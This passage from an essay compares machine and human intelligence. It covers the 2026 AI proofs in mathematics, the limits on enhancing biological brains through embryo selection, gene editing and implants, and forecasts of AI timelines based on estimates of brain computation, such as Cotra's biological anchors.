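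There is also direct evidence that machines can form new concepts. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) describes how researchers found chess concepts in AlphaZero that were new to people, and then taught them to grandmasters. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so it could not have taken these concepts from human games. In *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables* (2019), Ried, Eva and colleagues built a much smaller learning program that formed abstract concepts and used them in new situations. Chess is an easy case because its rules are fixed and every game has a clear result. Even so, if the barrier exists, it limits one way of training, not machines in general. Genewein and colleagues suggest that learning by interaction might overcome it, though checking new concepts against the physical world would take as long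 as the experiments.

### Was the mathematics of 2026 original?

Mathematics is a good test of the barrier, because language models have learned it mostly from human writing and a proof is either right or wrong. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved at least 372 long-standing problems out of about 4,000 it had given them, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). On average, a solution took as much computing as three hours of reasoning by OpenAI's public models. One result was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich said that a person who had done this would get "an instant Fields Medal", as Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI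 release*.

The full Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, followed in November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) describes the result as a four-page note with 17 million lines of computer-checkable proof.

These proofs were not in the training data, so a model trained on human mathematics can clearly go beyond what people have discovered, but it is less clear whether it can go beyond their concepts. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) traces novelty to three operations: composition, which combines existing ideas; analogy, which applies an idea from one field to another; and abstraction, which creates a new basic idea that makes new thoughts possible. A machine could prove a famous conjecture using only composition and analogy.

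*Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) lists the contributions for which human mathematicians should still get credit, including choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating concepts and organising a theory. Machines now seem able to make decisive observations, since it is hard to see how anyone could settle such old problems without them. But people chose the 4,000 problems, and they had posed the Riemann hypothesis long before. Fields Medal winners have warned that companies may close off lines of research by solving famous problems without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. Vamsi Pritham Pingali, a mathematician in Bengaluru, was more impressed, telling The Indian Express that OpenAI's model had "solved entire research programmes".

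A definition that a machine introduced for one problem, and that mathematicians then found useful for many others, would be better evidence of a new concept. The idea of a group, for instance, arose in the study of equations and later became essential in physics. Nobody can yet say whether the 2026 proofs contain anything comparable, because mathematicians will probably need years to work through them. Machines may therefore still be unable to invent such concepts, but this has not stopped them from doing work that would earn a person the highest honours in mathematics.

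### Is there a scale on which machines could pass people?

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the writer Kevin Kelly (2017) objects to the question itself, arguing that intelligence is not a single quantity and so "smarter than humans" has no meaning. A squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but that does not rank squirrels above or below people in intelligence. Nor can zoologists rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus by intelligence. Kelly expects machines to exceed people in many dimensions, but he doubts that one machine will ever do everything better, because any design involves trade-offs. He observes that no industrial machine beats an average person at every physical task.

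Wilczek agrees with part of this. He said in his talk that intelligence takes many forms and that it is a mistake to speak of AI as if it were one thing. Genewein and colleagues, by contrast, place machines on a continuum of intelligence. Two of them, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, had earlier proposed a formula for it:

intelligence = sum over all computable tasks of 2^(−K) × V

V is the agent's expected score on a task, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the task. Simple tasks have a smaller K, so they count for more. The result is a single number, but it depends on the weights. Someone who gave more weight to remembering where acorns are hidden could rank the agents differently.

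Kelly is therefore right that we don't have to use any single scale, but machines could surpass people without one. If a machine is at least as good as a person at every task on a list, and better at some, it is better overall however the tasks are weighted. Task parity requires only comparing the two one task at a time. The trade-offs Kelly describes are real for a single network of limited size. A person has only one brain, but a computer can store many specialised networks and run whichever one suits the task.

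Kelly's argument about materials is stronger. Any general-purpose computer could in theory carry out any computation, given unlimited time and memory, but in practice different materials make different kinds of thinking fast and efficient. Kelly infers that very human-like thought will need something very like human tissue, and that the closer engineers get to that tissue, the cheaper having a child becomes by comparison. For most purposes, a machine doesn't need to think exactly as a person does. But if someone wanted a mind with precisely the human mixture of strengths and weaknesses, having a child might remain the cheapest way to make one, even after engineers had learned to build a brain.

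## Could biological intelligence gain the machine's advantages?

People may learn to produce biological minds better than ordinary human ones, or to improve the minds they already have. If brains could gain the machine's advantages this way, the lead of machines would be less permanent than Wilczek's claim suggests. However, the physics of brains limits how much they could improve.

### Heat, wiring and the skull

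The brain turns the 20 watts it uses into heat. About three-quarters of a litre of blood carries this heat away each minute, leaving the brain roughly 0.4 degrees warmer than it arrived. If neurons fired ten times as often and the brain's energy use rose in proportion, the brain would need 200 watts, twice what the whole body uses now. At the present blood flow, the blood would leave more than 4 degrees warmer, which is as dangerous as a very high fever. Even with a tenfold gain, neurons would still be about a million times slower than transistors.

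Thicker nerve fibres carry pulses faster. In fibres with an insulating sheath, speed rises in proportion to width, so doubling the speed takes a fibre twice as wide, with four times the volume per centimetre. Suppose that long fibres fill 40 percent of a brain, and that the brain becomes L times as wide when they thicken. The other tissue keeps its volume, but the fibres also have to be L times as long, so

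L³ = 0.6 + 0.4 × 4 × L

The solution is about 1.42. The brain would be nearly three times as large, and its signals would cross it only 1.4 times as fast because they would have farther to travel.

Adding neurons causes similar trouble. If each neuron connected to the same fraction of the others, doubling the number of neurons would quadruple the number of connections. Large brains avoid this by connecting each neuron to a smaller fraction of the others, so signals between distant regions have to pass through more neurons.

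Birth limits brain size less strictly. A newborn's head is already a tight fit for the mother's pelvis, but the brain more than triples in size afterwards, and a Caesarean avoids the pelvis.

No improved brain will come near a chip's speed. But people differ greatly in ability even though their neurons are subject to the same physical limits, and part of that difference is genetic, so more modest improvements are possible.

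### Choosing among embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually yields several embryos, and a clinic can test a few cells from each. Geneticists have linked many DNA variants to slightly higher or lower results in intelligence tests. Adding up their effects gives a polygenic score, and parents could choose the embryo that scores highest. On average, it should beat a randomly chosen embryo by

gain = 15 × √(v/2) × i

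where 15 points is the standard deviation of intelligence (IQ) test results, a measure of how widely they spread. The share of the variation between people that the score accounts for is v, and halving it allows for siblings being more alike than strangers. The last term, i, is how many standard deviations the best of several random draws lies above the average. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 3.24 for a thousand.

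Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, assumed a spread of 7.5 points among a couple's embryos, which corresponds to a v of one half. That gives 11.5 points for the best of ten, the figure that *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) reports from their simulation of 10 million couples. Later estimates are lower. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis from 2016 and 2017, found that common variants explain about 33 percent of the variation in existing test results, which caps the gain at 9 points. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* calculates a gain of 6 points, equivalent to a v of about 13 percent. The same formula extends each estimate to other numbers of embryos:

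| Embryos to choose from | Shulman and Bostrom's assumption (v = 50%) | Ceiling for common variants (v = 33%) | Critic's estimate (v = 13%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 points | 3 points | 2 points |
| 10 | 12 points | 9 points | 6 points |
| 100 | 19 points | 15 points | 10 points |
| 1,000 | 24 points | 20 points | 13 points |

Six points is less than the average difference of 8 between two tests that the same person takes a month apart. But a small rise in a group's average has a large effect at the extremes. Six points would make people with scores above 145 about three and a half times as common among the selected children. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* suggests that more than a tenth of Americans are unlikely ever to use IVF. Even if a tenth did, such people would become only about a quarter more common in the whole population.

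Clinics would achieve less than the table suggests. Few couples have ten embryos (the median is around five), and the best one may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. When *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* modelled these losses with data from two groups of IVF patients, the gain from the best score available in 2016 fell from about 3 points to between 0.4 and 0.7. The same proportional loss would reduce a gain of 6 points to about 1.

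A score can reflect family circumstances as well as genes, but a couple's embryos would all grow up in the same family, so the score may predict less about the differences between them. Emily Merchant, quoted by UC Davis, says that the latest score for years of education accounts for about 15 percent of the variation among unrelated white Americans, about 5 percent among siblings, and almost none among people of colour. Companies that sell embryo tests report that scores for intelligence itself lose less predictive power among siblings. The effects on health are also uncertain. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, which examined scores for breast cancer, advises against routinely choosing embryos by such scores alone, partly because nobody has established the long-term effects on children.

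### Many generations in a dish

The hundreds of embryos in the table's lower rows would require eggs made from other cells, such as skin cells. If laboratories could make eggs this way, they could also repeat the selection without waiting for anyone to grow up. They would pick the best embryos, turn their stem cells into sperm and eggs within six months or so, cross these to make new embryos, and start again. Ten rounds would take about five years. *Iterated embryo selection* says the method could in theory raise heritable traits by several standard deviations.

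Shulman and Bostrom thought that selection alone would probably have significant but not drastic effects over 50 years, and that making eggs and sperm from stem cells could allow very large changes. But the stem-cell procedure needs many donors to avoid inbreeding, so the children would be only distantly related to the people who raised them. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that a first batch would cost $1 million to $100 million. Researchers also base the genetic scores used for selection on people within the ordinary range, and nobody knows whether the effects of thousands of variants would still add up in a child far outside it.

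Even a very gifted child would lack most of what makes machines different. A commenter on *SRG 4*, a reading group's guide to part of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, imagines people who surpass the mathematician John von Neumann by more than he surpassed most of his colleagues. They could probably master any field, but they would not have the time or memory to master all of them. Cloning would not help much either, because a clone has the same genes as the original person but must learn everything from scratch.

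### Editing genes

Gene editing could add variants that neither parent carries. In 2018 He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. The changes did not match the natural protective variant, and they seem to have differed from cell to cell. Doctors have had more success with patients already born. In 2023 regulators approved a treatment for sickle-cell disease that edits blood-forming cells outside the body, and in 2025 doctors treated a baby's rare liver disorder with a gene editor they had made just for that child.

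Each of these cases involved a single gene whose role biologists understood. Intelligence depends on thousands of variants, and a polygenic score can predict it without anyone knowing which variants are causes. Variants that lie close together on a chromosome are usually inherited together, so one with no effect can predict intelligence as well as a nearby one that affects it, but editing the first would do nothing. Every cut also risks damage elsewhere in the DNA. If each edit had a 1 percent chance of serious harm, only 37 percent of embryos would be unharmed after 100 edits (0.99¹⁰⁰). Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, a company that tests embryos, says in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away". Herasight's tests compete with editing, but the technical problem is real.

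### One generation against 25 years of computing

A child born from an embryo selected today will start work around 2050. Selecting from ten embryos, with none lost, would add 6 to 12 IQ points. Ordinary social change has produced a similar gain. *SRG 4* notes that average IQ scores rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century, or 7.5 points in 25 years, although the rise may have ended.

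For machines, Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, and that better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold a year over the last decade. If both trends continued for 25 years, the gains would be

hardware: 1.5²⁵ ≈ 25,000

algorithms: 3²⁵ ≈ 850 billion

Together, the hardware and algorithm gains come to about 2 × 10¹⁶, not counting any growth in spending. The algorithm figure is hard to believe. It implies that a training run that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take about 10¹⁵, which one H100 could do in roughly a second. The algorithm trend must slow down, and the hardware trend may too.

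A much more cautious assumption is that algorithms stop improving now and hardware keeps its pace for only ten years. A dollar would then buy 58 times as much computing, nearly six doublings. This gain is not directly comparable with points on an intelligence test, and Genewein and colleagues leave open whether ability grows in proportion to computing or much more slowly. But even if each doubling brings only one small step in ability, hardware at its present rate would provide a step about every 20 months, while selection provides one per generation. Machines can also use each improvement at once, whereas selection does nothing for people already born.

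### Wiring brains to computers

Implants could help people who are already adults. A brain-computer interface records the activity of neurons through electrodes, and a program decodes what the person is trying to do. In 2023 a Stanford team enabled a woman who had lost her speech to produce 62 words a minute by trying to talk, though the program got about a quarter of them wrong. A San Francisco team reached 78 words a minute that year. In 2024 a California trial achieved 97 percent accuracy at about 32 words a minute.

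Zheng and Meister count five letters a word and one bit a letter, which makes these rates 5, 6.5 and 3 bits a second before any deduction for errors. By the same count, conversation at 200 words a minute carries 17 bits a second. In 2024 the first person with a Neuralink implant moved a cursor at 8 bits a second by the company's measure, slightly slower than its engineers could with a mouse. These results are valuable for people who cannot speak or move, but a healthy person would communicate faster by talking.

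More electrodes will raise these rates, and implants may become faster than speech. But if Zheng and Meister are right that deliberate thought runs at about 10 bits a second, people would still not have a machine's bandwidth. *SRG 4* attributes a similar argument to Bostrom, who also pointed to the health risks of surgery and doubted that implants could copy knowledge between brains.

Implants might do more for the senses. After Wilczek's talk, Rodney Brooks predicted that household robots would detect a person's breathing from disturbances in Wi-Fi signals and see the warm patch where someone had just been sitting. The computer scientist Daniel Hillis asked whether people would also have new senses by then. Brooks thought they might, but perhaps not within ten to twenty years. A person can get most of the benefit without an operation by looking at a screen that shows what the robot detects.

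### Coexistence or merger?

Wilczek foresaw an "ecology of intelligence" in which enhanced people, autonomous machines and networks would interact for decades, without one kind quickly pushing out the others. He expected children who used smart devices from the start to think differently from today's adults. He considered the long overlap fortunate because it would give people and machines time to learn morality together. In his view, nobody can program morality, because people learn it by dealing with one another.

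His hope depends on his slow timetable, which the mathematics of 2026 has already put in doubt. People and machines may well still live side by side for decades, but they may have much less time to learn from experience before the machines are more capable than people.

In *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, Pearce (2020) predicts co-evolution, in which people remain biological, rewrite their genes and use ever smarter software. He considers two other popular scenarios unlikely: fusion, in which people join their minds to AI through implants and eventually move into computers, and replacement, in which machines leave people behind.

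Pearce's main reason is that he thinks digital computers will never be conscious. He suggests that a brain uses quantum states to bind colours, edges and movements into one experience. These states may last only about 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, roughly a trillionth as long as a nerve pulse. Pearce admits that this is conjecture, but says future instruments could test it. He also argues that a machine has to solve this binding problem before it can perceive a fast-changing scene and act intelligently in it. Waymo's cars are strong evidence against that, since they do both in city traffic with digital computers.

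Pearce concedes that genetic enhancement looks too slow to compete with machines, but argues that AI will provide better editing tools, which will produce cleverer people, who will in turn make better tools. Unless the tools work on adult brains, each round of this process will take a generation, because the children must grow up before they can improve the tools. An AI that can speed up genetics can presumably also speed up AI research, which doesn't have this delay.

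### Who gets the credit?

If a person using an AI system does something no unaided person could do, the advantage might belong to the person or to the AI. One commenter on *SRG 4* argued that a team of people and ever better AI has no upper limit to its intelligence. Another replied that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. The first agreed, but said the AI still needed human initiative and had weaknesses that people could compensate for.

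Removing each part of a human-machine hybrid in turn shows how much that part contributes. Suppose a person scores 40 on some set of tasks, a machine 70, and the two together 85. The machine adds 45 points to the person's score, and the person adds 15 to the machine's. In chess, the person's contribution has shrunk. In 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament against grandmasters who also had computers, because the amateurs were better at guiding the machines. Programs have since become so strong that a person's advice seldom improves their play, so almost all of the hybrid's superhuman strength now comes from the machine.

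Genewein and colleagues considered defining superintelligence by this test, so that a system would qualify if it did virtually as well alone as with a large group of people. They chose a different definition, partly because this one could be much harder to meet. They also point out that even when people can add no useful thinking, somebody still has to decide which results are worth having.

Human performance also changes as tools improve. Genewein and colleagues observe that, in the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for the answer. They therefore limit people to the technology of 2010 and require a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of experts working together on one problem for ten years.

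Claims about task parity also need to specify which tools the human can use. A mathematician with the software of 2010 is a fixed standard, but if she can use the latest model, the standard rises as models improve. She can always hand the problem over and accept the model's answer, so if she knows when to do so, that model can never beat her, however little she contributes.

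## Can the brain be used as a yardstick for the date?

If computers can do what brains do, then a human brain shows that some finite amount of computation is enough for human thought. Several forecasters have tried to turn this into a date for task parity. They estimate how much computation a brain performs, or how much it took to produce one, and then calculate when engineers will be able to afford as much. If engineers need an amount R, have an amount A, and A grows by a factor of g each year, the wait in years is

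t = log(R/A) / log(g)

A millionfold shortfall in computation, for instance, takes 20 years to close if the amount doubles each year, and six if it grows tenfold each year. Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. FLOP/s is the number of these steps per second.

### Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written programs that did similar work. The retina looks for edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take

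100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions a second

Moravec took the brain to have 100,000 times the volume of the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain. By his own figures, the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so scaling by neurons instead would give 10¹², a hundredth as much.

He used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of that power, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov used his brain for chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But nobody had measured that efficiency, so he could have explained almost any ratio the same way.

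His dates changed as he revised the estimate and gave up hope of a large government project, as Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recounts:

| Time of estimate | Operations a second for a brain | Machine he had in mind | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A project on the scale of the Apollo programme | Mid-1980s |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | Late 1990s |
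| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
| 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

Nobody funded the Apollo-scale project. Supercomputers did pass 10¹² operations a second in the late 1990s, though scientists wanted them for physics. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) priced a chip capable of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at about $10,000, so the third forecast came true with a factor of ten to spare. The fourth came true early, at least for the processor, when Nvidia released a $1,599 gaming card in 2022 that could do about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second with 16-bit numbers.

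Moravec therefore predicted hardware well. He expected that hardware to make humanlike robots possible, but robots still fail at most improvised housework, while machines have overtaken people at much of mathematics. His paradox would have been a better guide than his chart to the order in which machines gained these abilities.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil was more ambitious. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he put the brain at 10¹⁶ calculations a second and fitted a curve to twentieth-century computers. It gives the calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

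S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Kurzweil's curve has the year in an exponent within an exponent, so its growth rate keeps rising. It gives about 5 × 10¹⁰ per $1,000 for 2005 and 10¹⁶ for 2023, but Nvidia's gaming card provided only about 10¹⁴, a hundredth of what he expected. The assumed acceleration explains the error. At the steady 1.5-fold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues report, 5 × 10¹⁰ in 2005 would become 7 × 10¹³ in 2023, close to the card's figure. At that rate, $1,000 will buy the computing power Kurzweil attributes to a brain in about 2034.

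Kurzweil also predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test by convincing judges in conversation that it was human. He expected the "singularity", a profound transformation of human abilities, in 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the argument for 2045. All human brains together do about 10²⁶ calculations a second, and $1,000 would buy that much computing power by the mid-2040s. If people spent $10¹² a year on computing, one year's purchases would have a billion times the computing power of all human brains. With steady growth, however, $1,000 would buy only about 10¹⁸ calculations a second in 2045, a hundred-millionth of the 10²⁶ that the argument assumes.

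In 2025 a chatbot passed a five-minute version of the Turing test, sooner than Kurzweil had predicted. Judges took it for the human more often than they chose the real person. This happened even though his hardware forecast was too optimistic, which suggests that the price of a brain's worth of computing does not determine when machines acquire a given ability.

### How much does a brain compute?

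Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. He concluded that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is plausibly enough to match the brain's performance. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, and saw less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed.

His preferred method counts signals at synapses and assigns each one a cost in arithmetic:

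| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Signals per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per signal | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

One FLOP is enough to add a synapse's strength to a running total. A hundred would also cover more complicated processing in the receiving cell. Many earlier estimates use the same method and would share any error in it, so their agreement is weak evidence.

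Carlsmith also considered scaling up from programs that imitate part of the brain, as Moravec did, and using the Landauer limit to cap the number of operations the brain could perform with the energy it uses. A fourth method measures communication within the brain. AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* estimated that the brain passes signals between its parts one to thirty times as fast as the best supercomputer of the time. It projected from 2015 prices that hardware with the brain's communication capacity would cost $100 an hour sometime between 2022 and 2029.

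None of these methods finds the least computation that human thought requires. Carlsmith compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows how many bricks are enough for a bridge, but a better design might use far fewer, and the bricks may be useless without other materials. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which already reaches his central estimate, but it has far less memory than a brain.

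More importantly, a chip with enough computing power still needs a program. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. A date based on the computation needed to run a brain therefore leaves out the larger amount needed for training.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague, tried to include that expense in a 2020 report. She asked when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how much computation this would take, so she used several quantities from biology as guides, or anchors.

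The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, this is

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP

Cotra raised this to about 10²⁸ for her forecast, to allow for machines that learn less efficiently than children.

For the neural-network anchors, she imagined a network that used about 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of thought, somewhat more than a brain. She estimated its number of parameters, and used scaling laws to work out how many training examples it would need. The total is then

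FLOP per second of thought × seconds per example × number of examples

She called the length of an example the horizon. Epoch AI, a research institute, explains it as the amount of data needed to tell whether a change to the system has made it better or worse. Correcting a word takes seconds, but finding out whether a business plan works may take years. Her totals imply about 3 × 10¹³ examples, so an average horizon of 30 seconds gives roughly 10³¹ FLOP. A horizon of several hours needs about a thousand times as much, and a horizon of about a year needs about a million times as much.

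The genome anchor assumes that the network has only 750 million parameters, one for each byte of the human genome, because the genome was enough to specify a brain that can learn. Such a network needs far fewer examples, perhaps 10¹⁰. But evolution tests a genome over a lifetime, so each example is long. With a horizon of a year, or 3 × 10⁷ seconds, the total is 10¹⁶ × 3 × 10⁷ × 10¹⁰, or 3 × 10³³ FLOP.

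The evolution anchor is the total computation performed by all nervous systems since the first neurons. Tiny worms outnumber other animals by so much that Cotra could ignore the rest. If about 10²¹ animals were alive at any one time, and each nervous system performed 10⁴ FLOP/s, the total over 10¹⁶ seconds is 10⁴¹ FLOP.

| Anchor | FLOP to train, with the methods of 2020 | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
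| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She reserved the remaining 10 percent for the possibility that all the anchors are too low. Even the evolution anchor is not a safe upper limit, because it omits the computation needed to simulate the world in which the animals lived.

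Cotra then projected how cheap computing would become, how much developers would spend, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the requirement. Her median date was about 2052. In 2022 she moved it to 2040, partly because she now thought that AI able to automate AI research would be transformative enough.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review by the blogger Scott Alexander, attributes most of Cotra's error to her estimate of algorithmic progress. She had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, about 30 percent a year, and warned readers that she had spent the least time on this part. The actual rate was about 200 percent. Because of this and smaller errors, she forecast that effective computation would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually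 grew 10.7-fold. Closing a gap of twelve orders of magnitude takes 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one.

Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which allowed for AI speeding up its own development, gave a median date of 2043. When John Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's model, it gave 2030.

### A lifetime's computation and the training runs of 2026

Grok 4's training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is the largest that Epoch AI has been able to estimate. Later runs were probably larger. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a guess of about 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos. According to PC Gamer (2026), OpenAI used 100,000 Nvidia chips to train GPT-6 Astra. If each chip sustained 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for three months, the total would be about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

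These runs used 500 to 1,000 times the 10²⁴ FLOP of a human lifetime. Carlsmith's full range for the brain puts a lifetime between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP, so the largest runs have passed even the highest figure. Training runs reached 10²⁴ FLOP by about 2022, but the models they produced were much less capable than an educated adult, so a lifetime's computation was evidently not enough with the learning methods of that time. By this measure, machines have not reached resource parity in learning, unless the brain computes much more than Carlsmith estimates.

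Cotra's figures assume the methods of 2020, so the comparison with her table needs adjusting. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year, 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to 3⁶ times as much in 2020, or about 7 × 10²⁹. This is well above her lifetime anchor and about a fourteenth of the short-horizon one. At 10.7-fold annual growth, developers would reach the short-horizon anchor in about a year, the medium-horizon one in four and a half years and the evolution anchor in eleven. The midpoint of her weights falls within the medium-horizon anchor, so her method with corrected growth rates gives a date of about 2031. These estimates assume that present growth continues, which becomes harder to believe with each added year.

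Cotra forecast a single event, the arrival of AI that transforms the economy. But AI is reaching parity with humans at very different times for different kinds of work, and a FLOP total alone cannot indicate the order.

### Do the anchors say anything about dates?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2021 that the brain cannot be used to predict when AI will arrive, because a brain and a machine may use a resource so differently that the amount one needs cannot be inferred from the amount the other needs. The brain runs on 20 watts, for example, but nobody could have predicted the arrival of AI by asking when computers would have 20 watts to run on.

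Language models train with far less computation per word than people use. Training the largest version of Llama 3 took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for 15 trillion tokens, or about 2.5 × 10¹² FLOP per token. A person who hears 200 million words while their brain performs 10²⁴ FLOP uses 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per word, about a thousand times as much even if each word counts as two tokens. Much of the brain's computation is for seeing and moving, but the gap remains large.

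Yudkowsky thinks dates depend mainly on what engineers know, and that more computing power is a poor substitute for knowledge. *Bio Anchors*, an online index of posts about the dispute, reproduces a challenge that is roughly to play Go at professional level using only the methods of 2006, but with 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion in 2016. If better methods simply halved the computing power needed every two and a half to three years or so, that much extra power should make up for the missing decade. It very probably would not, because in 2006 researchers were only starting to learn how to train neural networks with many layers.

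One reply is that Cotra used her anchors together to set rough bounds on the date, with requirements spanning 13 orders of magnitude, and never treated any single one as the answer. Alexander adds that AI has since advanced much as her approach implied, through more computing and steady improvements in efficiency, without the paradigm change Yudkowsky expected. An older precedent comes from the 1970s, when the AI pioneer John McCarthy believed that existing computers were powerful enough and only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec disagreed, and robots began to drive long distances once computers became about a hundred times faster.

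But Yudkowsky also predicted that Cotra's dates would prove too late. He reasoned that if current methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would look for better ones and probably find them before then. He was right that her dates were too late, but the reason was that current methods worked faster than she expected, not that a new paradigm replaced them.

The record since 2020 supports forecasting from computation much more than it supports using the brain to set the target. If computation grows tenfold a year, a thousandfold error in the estimate of the brain's computation moves the date by only three years. The growth rate matters more, and it has nothing to do with biology. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed early on that Cotra's elaborate model depended on a few such rates. Marius Hobbhahn, founder of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, warned that treating them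 as single numbers made the model overconfident. The model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

### Copying a brain

Whole-brain emulation means scanning a brain and simulating it neuron by neuron. It requires less understanding of thought than any other route, because engineers would copy the brain's parts and the behaviour would result from how they interact. Enthusiasts did something similar with the 6502, a processor from the 1970s, when they photographed its circuits and built a simulation that ran old video games. Carlsmith cites a study in which researchers applied the standard methods of neuroscience to that simulation. They found interesting structure but did not learn how the chip processed information.

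An emulation, however, has to include every feature of the brain that matters, and nobody knows which ones do. Engineers must slice and image the tissue, trace the neurons and synapses in the images, assign each one a realistic behaviour, and run the result with a simulated body. Assigning behaviour is the least developed of these stages. An image shows a synapse's location and size, but little about how its strength will change or how the cell responds to the many chemicals that spread between neurons. Neuroscientists cannot yet record all of a living neuron's inputs at once, so their models are hard to check.

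| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Complete in 1986 | Some behaviours, such as moving towards food |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Whole brain in 2024, with the nerve cord in 2025 | Predicts which neurons take part in feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex in 2025 | About 9 million neurons of the cortex, with wiring based partly on statistics |
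| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of cortex in 2024 | No emulation |

The worm is the most discouraging case. A researcher on OpenWorm, a project to simulate it, told Carlsmith that more than 30 years after the worm's nervous system was mapped, no model captured even half of what it does. A 2024 simulation, BAAIWorm, steered a virtual body towards food, but its makers had to adjust the connection strengths until the network's activity resembled a real worm's. Modelling the fly has gone better. A simple model based on its wiring correctly predicted the effects of switching many neurons on or off, though this is far from reproducing a fly's whole life.

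Six years after Gershenfeld spoke hopefully about scanning mouse brains, a large team had mapped about 1/500 of a mouse brain, which required 1.6 million gigabytes of data. Mapping a human brain at the same resolution would require over 2 trillion gigabytes, more than a million times the fast memory of Google's largest AI installation.

Estimates of the computing power needed depend on the level of detail. Carlsmith cites a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom with figures from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, for a model of groups of neurons, to 10⁴³, for one that follows single molecules. Most participants at a workshop expected a figure between 10¹⁸, enough to simulate the pulses, and 10²⁵, enough to include much of the cells' chemistry. The mouse simulation ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer with a capacity of about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and took about 32 seconds to simulate one second. Simulating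 a human brain in the same detail and in real time would need about 300,000 Fugakus, or roughly 10²³ FLOP/s, which is within the range most participants expected.

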